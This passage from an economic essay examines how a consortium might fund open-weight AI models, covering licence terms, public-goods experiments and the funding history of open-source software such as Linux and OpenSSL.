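The left side is how much one more member reduces the value of membership for each existing member. The right side is how much the newcomer's contribution reduces each existing member's bill. Buchanan also let the club choose how big a pool to build, so the best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other.

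Copies of a model don't run out, so a new member causes no crowding. If the members also don't compete with each other, admitting another firm does them no harm. The consortium should then admit every firm that will pay, and exclude firms only to make them contribute.

If members compete with each other, each newcomer reduces the others' competitive advantage. In the table below, the programme costs $2 billion a year, and a firm that had the model to itself would gain $100 million. The last three columns differ in how much of that gain comes from winning customers from firms without the model. That part is assumed to shrink steadily to zero as the consortium grows to include all fifty firms. All figures are in millions of dollars.

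| Members | Cost to each | Net gain if no firms compete | Net gain if $50 million comes from rivals' customers | Net gain if $70 million comes from rivals' customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | −19.4 | −27.1 |
| 30 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 3.7 | −8.1 |
| 37 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 9.2 | −5.5 |
| 44 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 10.7 | −6.9 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 | −10 |

When $50 million depends on rivalry, the best club size is 44 members. Each member gains only $0.7 million more than it would in a club of 50, so turning away the last six firms would hardly be worthwhile. When $70 million depends on rivalry, every member loses money even at the best size, because keeping the club small leaves too few members to share the cost.

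In practice, which firms join matters more than how many, though the fifty firms in the table are all equal rivals. A consortium of firms from industries that don't compete with each other could grow large without this problem.

The best consortium for its members may also be smaller than the best one for the public. Crowding at a swimming pool makes everyone in it worse off, but when a bank loses its advantage because a competitor has the same model, much of what it loses goes to the competitor and to customers who pay lower prices. Releasing the weights gives the model to every competitor for free, so members then need some other reason to pay.

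### Benefits that outsiders cannot download

One reason to pay for membership is a say over the models, including their sizes and features, which Lambert suggested members might get. Outsiders would have no vote, but nothing would be withheld from the public release. Amazon's Ergo shows how a vote might be useful. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that the model handles only text and that Amazon neither designed nor tested it for uses that EU law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Amazon also has no option to run it for customers entirely within the EU. A European firm with a vote could have pressed for changes on all three points. But each vote counts for less as the membership grows, and a firm that wants the same features as everyone else will get them without joining.

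A consortium could also release the weights but keep the training data and recipe for members. That excludes outsiders fairly well, although staff change jobs and competitors can train their own models on the released model's output. It would also make the model much less open. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that outside researchers can't verify claims about a model's safety without its training data and post-training methods. Few members would value the benefit, since a member that never trains large models, such as a bank, has little use for the recipe. The benefit would also have to compete with free alternatives, such as the full training recipe that NVIDIA (2026) published for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, along with much of the data used to refine it.

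Technical support is easy to restrict, because engineers can decline to help non-members. Restricting it reduces openness only slightly, as long as the documentation stays public. But anyone with the weights can learn to support the model, and a company that didn't pay for the training can charge less for that support.

Hosted inference, in which the consortium runs the model on its own machines, is also easy to limit to members because users need an account. The weights can remain fully open, but other hosts can then offer the same model, so members gain an advantage only if the consortium's service is better or cheaper. Amazon, for example, can offer faster service. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a "Turbo" version of Ergo produces 2,200 tokens (fragments of text) a second on Amazon's own chips, compared with more than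 400 for the standard service. A consortium without its own chips would struggle to match that speed. It could still sell computing time to members at cost, but they would save only another host's profit margin.

### How much early access would be worth

Early access excludes outsiders well while it lasts. Moonshot already gives its own customers a short head start. It offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it released the weights on 27 July, and it planned a twelve-day gap for the next version, K3.1 Pro (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot kept the weights to itself during these periods, but a consortium that gave them to fifty members would have fifty places from which they could leak.

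Each month of members-only use also puts the public release a month further behind the closed models. Suppose the consortium's model is four to six months behind when it is finished, like the best open models today. If members have it to themselves for three months, the public release will be seven to nine months behind, and if they have it for six, ten to twelve months behind.

The members-only period must be long enough that a firm would lose more by waiting than by contributing. Suppose the $2 billion programme produces one model a year, and each firm's $100 million benefit arrives evenly over the year. Having the model a month early is worth about $8.3 million, so a firm that expects the others to pay regardless will contribute $40 million only if it would otherwise wait more than 4.8 months. The public release would then be roughly nine to eleven months behind the closed models, slightly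 worse than the eight to nine months that Lambert estimates for American open models before Ergo. The wait could be shorter if the early months were worth more. For example, if half the benefit came in the first three months, a wait of about two and a half months would be enough.

This calculation assumes that firms have no good free alternative. At present they do, which limits how long the consortium can usefully hold its model back. If its new model is two months behind the closed ones and the best free models are five months behind, members have only three months before companies outside the consortium release a free model that is as good. If the consortium waited five months to release its model, it would be two months behind the other free models when the public got it. To wait five months without falling behind them, the consortium would have to match the best closed models from the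 start.

Early access could therefore raise substantial money mainly if companies stopped giving their models away. A late release might still be useful if it were fully open, since few of today's strong models are, but members would be paying for the months of access before that release.

### Charging companies that sell the model

A developer can also let everyone download a model but restrict who may sell access to it, as several did in 2026. Under Amazon's licence for Ergo, a company that runs models for others must sign a separate agreement with Amazon before offering Ergo to customers if its total revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months (AI Founders, *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download*, 2026). The threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue from any source, so a large company needs Amazon's agreement even if its hosting business is small. Companies can use Ergo internally,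 or to power features of their own products, without paying.

The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has the same $20 million threshold but covers more uses. A company above the threshold that sells access to models needs an agreement before any commercial use of K3 other than internal use. A large cloud company would therefore need one even to add K3 to the office software it sells. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for the earlier K2 model required the largest commercial users only to display the model's name.

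The Linux Foundation offers a much more permissive licence called OpenMDW. Users may do what they like with the released material, including selling access to it, as long as they pass on the licence and any notices with each copy. Nvidia uses the licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenMDW covers only what a developer chooses to release, so a model released under it may not be fully open.

| | Ergo | Kimi K3 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
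|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies that sell access to models, with group revenue above $20 million in twelve months | The same companies | Nobody |
| What the agreement covers | Selling access to Ergo or a customised version | Any commercial use except internal use | Not applicable |
| Displaying the model's name | Not required | Required in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, with some exceptions | Not required |
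| Notable further term | Users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards | Customers of approved hosts need no agreement of their own | Users who sue over patents or copyright in the model lose their rights, unless they were sued first |

Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* lists Amazon among the companies that helped develop OpenMDW, yet Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Amazon and Nvidia probably license their models differently because they sell different things. Nvidia can profit whichever company hosts Nemotron, because most hosts use its chips. Amazon sells hosting, so a competitor that offered Ergo without paying could take the business the model was meant to attract.

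Moonshot has a different reason to charge. Chinese developers had been giving their models away while other companies earned some of the revenue they might have collected, according to *Kimi's tightrope* in Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects). Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone, and had to temporarily stop accepting new customers after K3's launch. The new licence lets other companies meet the demand while Moonshot takes a share of the proceeds. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

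These terms should be easier to enforce against hosts than against most other users, because hosts have to advertise. KIberblick reported that modified copies of Ergo without its safeguards were circulating within a day of its release, in breach of the licence. Enforcement is uncertain even against hosts. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* warns that legal frameworks designed for software leave significant gaps when applied to AI models.

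A consortium could charge companies a share of the revenue they earn from selling access to the model, and exempt its members. If the share were 30%, a cloud company that earned over $133 million a year from hosting the model would save more than its $40 million membership fee. A bank that only uses the model internally would save nothing, since that use is already free. The exemption would therefore attract hosts, but the consortium would need to give ordinary users another reason to join.

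It would be hard to fund the programme from fees alone. To raise $2 billion a year from a 30% fee, the consortium would need paying hosts to earn about $6.7 billion a year from its model, or about a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. Hosts could also switch to a free model of similar quality, so the consortium could charge only for what its model offered beyond the free one.

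The fee also creates a political risk. Interconnected points out that the American government might struggle to stop companies from downloading a Chinese model, but could more easily forbid them from signing a contract with its developer. A consortium with Chinese members would face the same problem if it required American hosts to sign contracts.

### Whether these models are still open

Critics object that a model with such a licence isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. Dolan (2026) cited both rules in *For Approval* when submitting OpenMDW to the Initiative in August 2026. A licence that charges large hosting companies seems to break both rules, because it singles out one group and one kind of business. Some users on the Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 argued that the model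 isn't even open-weight, since large companies need permission to serve it.

The developers answer partly that they don't use the stricter term. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "fully open-weights", and Moonshot no longer describes its licence as a modified version of MIT, a well-known open-source licence. The economic defence is that training is expensive and the fee falls on companies that profit from selling the result. The AI writer Julien Simon, quoted by AI Founders, calls Ergo's condition "a revenue gate, not a ban".

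These aren't open-source licences, as critics say, but the models are still open-weight in the usual sense because anyone can download and run them. Users with their own servers, such as a hospital, lose almost nothing from the restriction, while those who depend on a hosting company may have fewer to choose from and may pay part of the fee. Within two days of Ergo's release, six outside hosts were offering it on OpenRouter, but most were small, and it isn't known whether any large host has signed with Amazon.

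The revenue threshold also matters a lot. AI Founders cite a comparison of licences which found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 applies its hosting condition only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, 500 times Amazon's limit. A consortium could set a similarly high threshold to collect from the largest cloud companies while leaving smaller hosts free to compete.

### When free weights are expensive to use

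A model with no licence fee can still be too expensive for most people to run. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs a server with several data-centre chips. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a permissive licence, but NVIDIA recommends at least eight of its B200 chips to run the full version on one machine.

Tan and colleagues argue that the need to pay for computing power changes what kind of good an open model is. They compare the model to a library whose books are free to read, but whose collection is so large that visitors can't find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still a public good, but the guide is a toll good, or club good, so the library as a whole works like a club. Similarly, people can copy a model's weights for free but must pay for the computing power that makes them useful.

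The comparison explains why releasing the weights doesn't give everyone equal access. But computing power is an ordinary private good, not a toll good, and competition between hosts should push its price towards the cost of the chips and electricity. A revenue-share licence does add a toll on top of that cost, because the developer can charge for permission to sell the model even though granting that permission uses up nothing.

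Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for running models as well as training them. That would help people who can't afford to use an open model, but it would also commit governments to a bill that grows with every new user.

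## Experiments on voluntary funding of shared goods

A purely self-interested firm would pay little or nothing towards an open model that others were going to fund anyway. In experiments, people usually pay something towards a shared good, and economists have spent decades measuring how much they pay, how long they keep paying and which rules lead them to pay more.

### The standard game

John Ledyard's *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1995) describes a simple experiment. An experimenter gives four students $5 each, and each privately puts some, all or none of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. If everyone gives $5, each leaves with $10. But a student gets back only fifty cents of each dollar they give, so they do better by keeping the money, whatever the others do.

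In general, each player earns

y − g + a × G

Here y is the money the player starts with, g is the amount the player gives, G is the total the group gives, and a is the amount each player gets back for every dollar anyone gives. A player earns more by free-riding whenever a is less than one, but the group as a whole gains from giving if a multiplied by the number of players is more than one.

Ledyard found that groups typically give 40% to 60% of what they could, though some people give everything and others nothing. When the same people play repeatedly, giving usually falls, and how far depends on how much each player gets back for every dollar they give. Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas ran ten rounds with groups of four and ten. Giving fell only from 60% to 57% when players got back 75 cents per dollar, but from 43% to 17% when they got back 30 cents.

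A firm's return would be far lower. In the earlier square-root example, an extra dollar on a $2 billion budget was worth 2.5 cents to each firm. The closest laboratory evidence comes from groups of 40 and 100 people, who kept giving when each dollar returned 30 cents to the giver but gave significantly less when it returned 3 cents.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, call the decline in contributions over time a lingering puzzle. Part of the explanation is that many people give only if others do. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, cite a review of 18 studies that classed 62% of players as conditional cooperators. A few free-riders can therefore discourage a group that was mostly willing to pay.

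More people contribute when they can discuss the decision first. In an experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues, 31% of players contributed without discussion and 71% contributed after it. Firms considering a consortium would also discuss it first.

### What punishment changed

Players in the standard game can respond to a free-rider only by giving less themselves, which hurts everyone. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested a version in which players could punish free-riders directly. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round, plus 0.4 tokens for every token anyone in the group gave. In some rounds they could then see what each member had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings. One punishment point cost one token and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, while ten points cost 30 tokens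 and cut them to zero.

A player who cared only about money would never punish, because punishing cost tokens and the experimenters prevented anyone from building a reputation. Many players punished anyway, and giving rose sharply.

| | Average given, no punishment | Average given, with punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 of 20 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
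| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 of 20 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Punishment was expensive at first. After subtracting its cost, fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. Players who couldn't punish also saw only the group's total, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing who gave what.

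A consortium could publish each member's payments and withdraw votes or early access from those who fell behind. But free-riders in the Zurich experiment could not leave their group, while a firm can refuse to join a consortium and still download the weights. These penalties would therefore work better at keeping members paying than at getting firms to join.

### How often groups reach a threshold

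A frontier training run is closer to a game with a provision threshold. Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks ran one with groups of five, each player holding 55 tokens. The group needed 125 tokens, or 25 each. If it fell short, players got their contributions back, and if it raised too much, the surplus was lost. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) reports that these groups reached the threshold in 33% of rounds when the good's total value to the group was 1.2 times its cost. They succeeded in 59% of rounds when the value was twice the cost, and in 63% when it was three times the cost.

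Every player in these games would have gained from an equal split, and players got their money back if the group missed its target, yet groups still often failed. Alberti and Cartwright repeated the version in which the good was worth twice its cost. Their groups gave 124.7 tokens on average, almost exactly the 125 they needed, but succeeded only half the time. Totals kept moving above and below the target because players tried to give slightly less than their share.

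The researchers then changed how much money players had. Groups reached the threshold more often, 60% to 71% of the time, both when players had to give nearly everything and when they had plenty to spare. Groups did worst in between, when a player's share was large enough to be worth avoiding and someone else could cover it. This pattern is tentative because each version had only four or five groups.

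Croson and Marks also pooled earlier threshold experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2000. Refunds, discussion and a higher ratio of value to cost raised the success rate, while larger groups succeeded less often. Rebates, which return surplus contributions, had no clear effect. Groups also succeeded less often when players had to give a fixed amount or nothing. This is evidence for letting firms choose how much to pledge instead of charging a single membership fee, such as the $40 million in the earlier example.

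Refunds matter most when the threshold is high. Julian Rauchdobler and colleagues asked players what they would give at each possible threshold. Without a refund, the success rate fell from 75% at the lowest threshold to 17% at the highest. With a half refund, it fell from 73% to 27%, but with a full refund it was still 55% at the highest threshold.

| Rule | Experiment | How often the threshold was met |
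|---|---|---|
| No refund | Suleiman and Rapoport, threshold at 40%, 60% and 80% of the group's money | 85%, 80% and 39% |
| No refund | Rauchdobler and colleagues, highest threshold | 17% |
| Half refund | Rauchdobler and colleagues, highest threshold | 27% |
| Full refund | Rauchdobler and colleagues, highest threshold | 55% |
| Full refund | Croson and Marks, good worth 1.2, 2 and 3 times its cost | 33%, 59% and 63% |
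| Full refund | Alberti and Cartwright, good worth twice its cost | 50% to 71% |

A refund removes the fear of wasting money but leaves the temptation to let others pay. Dawes and colleagues tested these two motives separately in 1986. Seven people each held $5 and could contribute all of it or none. If at least three contributed, everyone received $10, so free-riders ended up with $15 and contributors with $10. In this basic version, 51% contributed. A refund raised that to 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the rules instead prevented free-riders from ending up with more than contributors, 86% contributed. With a threshold of five people, the three figures were 64%, 65% and 93%.

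This suggests that a consortium would gain more from reserving benefits for members than from offering a money-back guarantee. Those benefits would have to be large, though, because the experiment removed the entire advantage of free-riding.

### Paying people when the campaign fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract refunds signers and pays them a bonus if too few people sign. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) describes it as a Kickstarter campaign with refund bonuses. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas published the first laboratory test in 2017, and Tabarrok joined them for the 2021 study.

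In that study, groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project. Each person knew only how much the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and the group's combined value averaged 600. Everyone could see the running total and add to their pledge at any time. When a campaign failed, the basic version refunded the pledges, and the other versions added a 20% bonus, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

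Bonuses for early pledges raised the success rate by more than 50% relative to the basic version, so a 40% rate would rise to more than 60%. People kept giving in the second minute, though those pledges earned no bonus. Campaigns that paid bonuses on all pledges also succeeded more often than the basic version, but some missed the target because people rushed to pledge in the last seconds. A 10% bonus worked less well than a 20% one.

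Cason and colleagues calculate that the gains from extra successes covered the bonuses paid on failures, but a backer still has to promise the money in advance. If a $2 billion campaign fell just short, a 20% bonus on every pledge would cost the backer nearly $400 million, compared with at most $49 million in the earlier fifty-firm contract. Limiting the bonus to early pledges would reduce this cost.

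In later work, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that offering a bonus signals an organiser's confidence, because an organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay it. Their experiment supported this. Such a bonus could help a new consortium whose potential members doubt that it can build a good model.

### A real campaign with seed money

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested thresholds outside the laboratory. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households in Florida on behalf of a new university research centre. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. The letters varied in how much money the centre said it already had and whether it would return donations if the group fell short.

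| Money already raised | Still needed | Given without a refund promise | Given with a refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the cost increased donations more than fivefold. More households gave, and their average gift was larger. Promising a refund increased donations by only about a fifth. The letters can't show whether donors gave more because the goal was close or because they took the earlier gifts as a sign that the centre was worthwhile.

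Only the two campaigns that began with two-thirds of the money reached their target. For a $2 billion programme, starting with the same share would mean raising about $1.3 billion before asking the fifty firms for $13 million each. Large early commitments from a chip company or a government would probably attract other funding, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a small grant to be enough.

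### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a different use of outside money in 2018. Under quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up private donations according to how many people give as well as how much. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose one person gives $100 to a project. The square root of 100 is 10, and 10 squared is 100, so the sponsor adds nothing. If four people give $25 each, the square roots add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400, so the project receives $400 and the sponsor pays $300 of it.

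The formula corrects the incentive to give too little. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, an extra dollar from someone who has given c adds S/√c dollars to the project, so that person stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth √c/S dollars to them. These fractions add up to one across all donors, so the donors' combined benefit from the last dollar of funding is exactly one dollar, as Samuelson's condition requires.

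But the sponsor has to supply most of the money. In the square-root example with fifty firms, the formula would produce the best budget, about $3.1 billion. Each firm would choose to give $1.25 million, for a total of $62.5 million, and the sponsor would pay the remaining $3.06 billion. Quadratic funding is therefore mainly a way for governments or donors to choose which projects to fund, and they would still have to pay for a frontier model.

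Gitcoin, a platform that mostly supports open-source software connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has used versions of the formula since 2019. Its rounds have distributed tens of millions of dollars to thousands of projects. The sponsors' money is limited, so Gitcoin scales down the matching payments to fit. A donor's gift then takes some matching money away from other projects, which weakens the theoretical result.

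The rounds have also attracted fake identities and collusion. In the four-donor example, one person giving $100 through four accounts would attract the same $300 match as four real supporters. A project's owner could also secretly repay four friends their $25 each and keep the match. Gitcoin has responded by asking donors for evidence that they are distinct people and by reducing the match for donors whose choices closely overlap. Companies are easier to identify than anonymous cryptocurrency users, but a sponsor would still have to stop them from splitting donations among subsidiaries or repaying each other through other contracts.

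### From students to firms

The Zurich students earned about $32 each for two hours. A manager deciding on $40 million would be spending shareholders' money and would have to explain the decision to people who hadn't felt the same pressure to be fair. Training may also matter. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes found that groups of nurses reached funding thresholds more often than groups of economics and business students, who were more likely to end up giving nothing. Firms would therefore probably give less than the 40% to 60% that people give at first in experiments.

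Responses to incentives should carry over better. If students give more when their own return is higher or a refund protects them, firms, which can calculate their returns carefully, should respond similarly. The coordination failures also matter, because they happened in groups where everyone stood to gain. But firms can negotiate for months, sign binding contracts and check who else has signed, which most of these players could not do, so the laboratory success rates are not forecasts for a consortium.

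The largest gap in these experiments is that none included rivalry, where the shared good is worth less to one player because the others have it too. Croson and Marks tested only goods worth at least 1.2 times their cost. For the fifty firms discussed earlier, however, strong rivalry or a good free alternative made the joint gain smaller than the programme's cost, and better fundraising rules would not help in that case.

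Firms also differ more in size and need than the players in most experiments. When Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman gave players unequal amounts of money, groups met the highest threshold 12% of the time, compared with 39% in their earlier study, where players had equal amounts. Unlike the students, firms would not know exactly what the good was worth to them.

A consortium would also have less practice than Alberti and Cartwright's players, who had 25 attempts in about 45 minutes. In three of the five versions of the experiment, groups succeeded more often in the last five rounds than in the first five. A consortium that raised its budget annually would get one attempt a year, and after a failure it might lose the researchers it needed for the next one.

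## Funding histories of shared open-source software

Companies have shared the cost of open-source software for more than thirty years, and many of those that pay for it compete with each other. Anyone may use, change and share the code, so it is a public good much like a model's weights. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, its executive director, Jim Zemlin, wrote that there was not yet a "Linux" of AI models to compete with the large proprietary systems. How companies pay for Linux helps explain why.

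### How companies pay for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of Linux, the part that lets programs use a computer's hardware. Most web servers and all Android phones run on it. Companies support it mainly by paying their own engineers to work on it.

Corbet (*Development statistics for 6.19*, 2026) counted who wrote the 14,344 changes in the Linux kernel version released in February 2026. The changes came from 2,141 developers and at least 227 employers. Staff of known employers, most of them companies, wrote about 84% of the changes. People with no employer wrote 3.9%, consultants wrote 2.7%, and Corbet could not identify an employer for the remaining 9.8%. According to LWN, the news site that publishes these counts, the share from people with no employer was 6.5% in July 2025.

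No company dominates. Intel wrote 11.1% of the changes, Google 7.7% and Red Hat 5.8%. Chip and other hardware makers contribute a large share because customers are less likely to buy a device that Linux doesn't support. Most of the gain from a new driver (the code that operates a particular device) goes to the company that makes the device, so it pays for the driver even though everyone else gets it free. Thousands of small pieces of Linux are each funded this way by a single sponsor.

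Some companies also pay for work that benefits everyone. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into the kernel, approve other people's work. Meta's staff gave 11.8% of these approvals but wrote only 2.6% of the changes. Corbet treats the approvals as a sign of influence over the kernel, which may be part of what Meta gets for its money.

The companies do not need to agree on a budget for this work. One engineer can write a useful driver whatever the other 226 employers do, so contributions do not have to reach a minimum total before they produce anything useful.

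### What the foundations do with membership dues

Foundations pay for what surrounds the code, such as legal work, servers, events and training. The largest, the Linux Foundation, supports nearly 1,500 projects. It expected to take in $311 million in 2025 and spend about $285 million, of which $8.4 million, or 3%, would go to the kernel. The time developers spend on the kernel is probably worth far more than that. If each of the 2,141 developers spent a tenth of a year on it, at $200,000 for a full year, their work would be worth about $43 million. Both inputs are guesses, but somewhat lower ones would still put the value of the companies' labour well above the Foundation's spending on the kernel.

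The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is part of the Linux Foundation, oversees Kubernetes, software that companies use to run other software across many machines. Google created Kubernetes and handed it to the CNCF in 2015. The CNCF started with 22 members and had almost 800 according to CNCF (2026). Its mix of income sources is quite different from the Linux Foundation's.

| Source of income in 2025 | Linux Foundation (forecast) | CNCF |
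|---|---|---|
| Membership, including donations at the Linux Foundation | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| Services to projects | 26.8% | – |
| Event sponsorship and tickets | 18.8% | 73.0% |
| Training | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Other | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's (CNCF's) money comes from events. Its two largest conferences in 2025 had 12,418 registrations in London and 9,388 in Atlanta, and companies pay to show their products to those people. Only sponsors get a stand, so the CNCF can raise money from companies that would otherwise use Kubernetes without paying. Appeals for donations raise much less. The Linux Foundation's crowdfunding service collected $857,899 in 2025, less than 0.3% of the Foundation's income.

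Dues rise with membership level. A Linux Foundation Platinum member pays at least $500,000 a year and gets a seat on the board, a Gold member pays $100,000, and a Silver member pays $5,000 to $20,000, according to Ombredanne's *What are the membership levels in the Linux Foundation?* CNCF charges its own Gold members $100,000 on top of Linux Foundation membership, according to its *Membership Benefits*. Slides from CNCF (2024) priced Platinum membership for companies that use its software at $370,000 a year, with a three-year minimum commitment. The highest tier at LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI and data, costs at most $170,000.

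These sums are far smaller than the cost of a frontier-scale model. In the earlier example, each of fifty firms would have to pay $40 million a year, eighty times the minimum fee for a Platinum member. The Linux Foundation collects about $133 million a year in dues and donations from its 2,126 members, enough to fund the $2 billion-a-year programme for 24 days.

The commitments are also short. The Linux Foundation's *LF Membership Agreement* renews for twelve months at a time, and a member can leave by giving notice before 1 December. A software foundation can operate on such short commitments because the code still works after a member leaves, and the company's engineers often go on contributing. But a consortium halfway through a training programme could lose the whole project if a few large members left.

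### The upkeep that nobody paid for

Company engineers work on what benefits their employers most, which leaves gaps in shared code that no company sells. The classic case is OpenSSL, a code library that websites use to encrypt the data they exchange with visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, known as Heartbleed, that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Around half a million websites were vulnerable.

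Soon after the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold support and consulting, but its total income had never reached $1 million a year, and only one developer worked on it full time. Customers paid for the features they wanted, but nobody paid for a careful review of old code. The public donated about $9,000 in the week after the disclosure.

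Within three weeks, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and several other companies that relied on OpenSSL had joined the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, for a total of about $3.9 million. The Initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and later supported other neglected projects. Free-riding was easy to overcome because the damage was public and the sums were trivial for the companies. But the Initiative never became a permanent source of money large enough for the problem, and in 2020 the Linux Foundation folded it into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

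The next crisis involved Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. A small group of volunteers maintained it, mostly in their spare time. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed that an attacker could take control of a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Companies around the world spent weeks finding out which of their programs contained Log4j.

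The attacker behind the xz backdoor exploited the shortage of maintainers. One unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained authority to publish new versions and hid code in them that could have opened many Linux servers to an attacker. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual. Most servers had not yet installed the affected versions. Money might not have stopped such a patient attacker, but a project with a second paid maintainer would have been harder to pressure.

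Software security is close to a weakest-link good, like the flood banks in Hirshleifer's example. *Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites a survey by the software company Synopsys that found an average of 526 open-source components per application. If each component had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in a given year, and the flaws were independent, an application with 526 components would have a 41% chance of containing at least one. A company that looks after only the few components it knows well is still exposed to flaws in the rest, so somebody has to look after all of them, including those with no obvious sponsor.

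### Where security money has come from since

Funders have put more money into this work since Heartbleed. The main commitments, as the organisations announced them, were these:

| Date | Funder or programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Core Infrastructure Initiative | About $3.9 million over three years |
| October 2021 | OpenSSF members | $10 million |
| February 2022 | Alpha-Omega, from Microsoft and Google | $5 million to start |
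| May 2022 | Companies supporting an OpenSSF plan | $30 million in pledges |
| 2022–2024 | Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €23 million |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | $4 million in donations, and up to $100 million in credits for using its model |

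The May 2022 pledges followed the Log4j vulnerability and a meeting at the White House. The OpenSSF had drawn up a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and companies initially pledged a fifth of that. Alpha-Omega, which works alongside the OpenSSF, pays for security staff at important projects and for automated searches for vulnerabilities in thousands of smaller ones.

The German agency uses public money to pay maintainers under contract for specific work, and Log4j was among the projects it supported. Private donors had been giving these projects very little, so the government's money had few donations to replace.

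The 2026 grants respond to a newer problem, which is that AI models have become so good at finding flaws that maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. Anthropic provided usage credits with a much larger face value, but open-source projects shared these with large companies, they paid only for Anthropic's own model, and they probably cost the company less than their face value. The credits help people find flaws, but maintainers mostly need time to fix them.

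The cash in the table totals roughly $90 million over twelve years. The list leaves out smaller and later grants, and some of the pledges may overlap or never have been paid. The total is less than a twentieth of one year's budget for the $2 billion model programme. The funding shows that rival companies will pay jointly for upkeep when the sums are in the millions and a failure has frightened them. This is the more hopeful part of the record for the upkeep of open models, though most of the money came late.

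### What open-source software is worth

In 2024, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou published the most widely quoted estimate of the value of open-source software. They calculated that rebuilding the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the packages were worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use them. The gap seems to show how much companies gain from sharing.

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software has no price, and its users don't have to report using it. Hoffmann explains that the study replaced price with the wages a company would have to pay programmers to write the same code again. For quantity, it used one dataset on the open-source components in software that companies sell and another on those in their websites. Together, the datasets covered tens of thousands of firms, according to The Stack,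 a technology news site.

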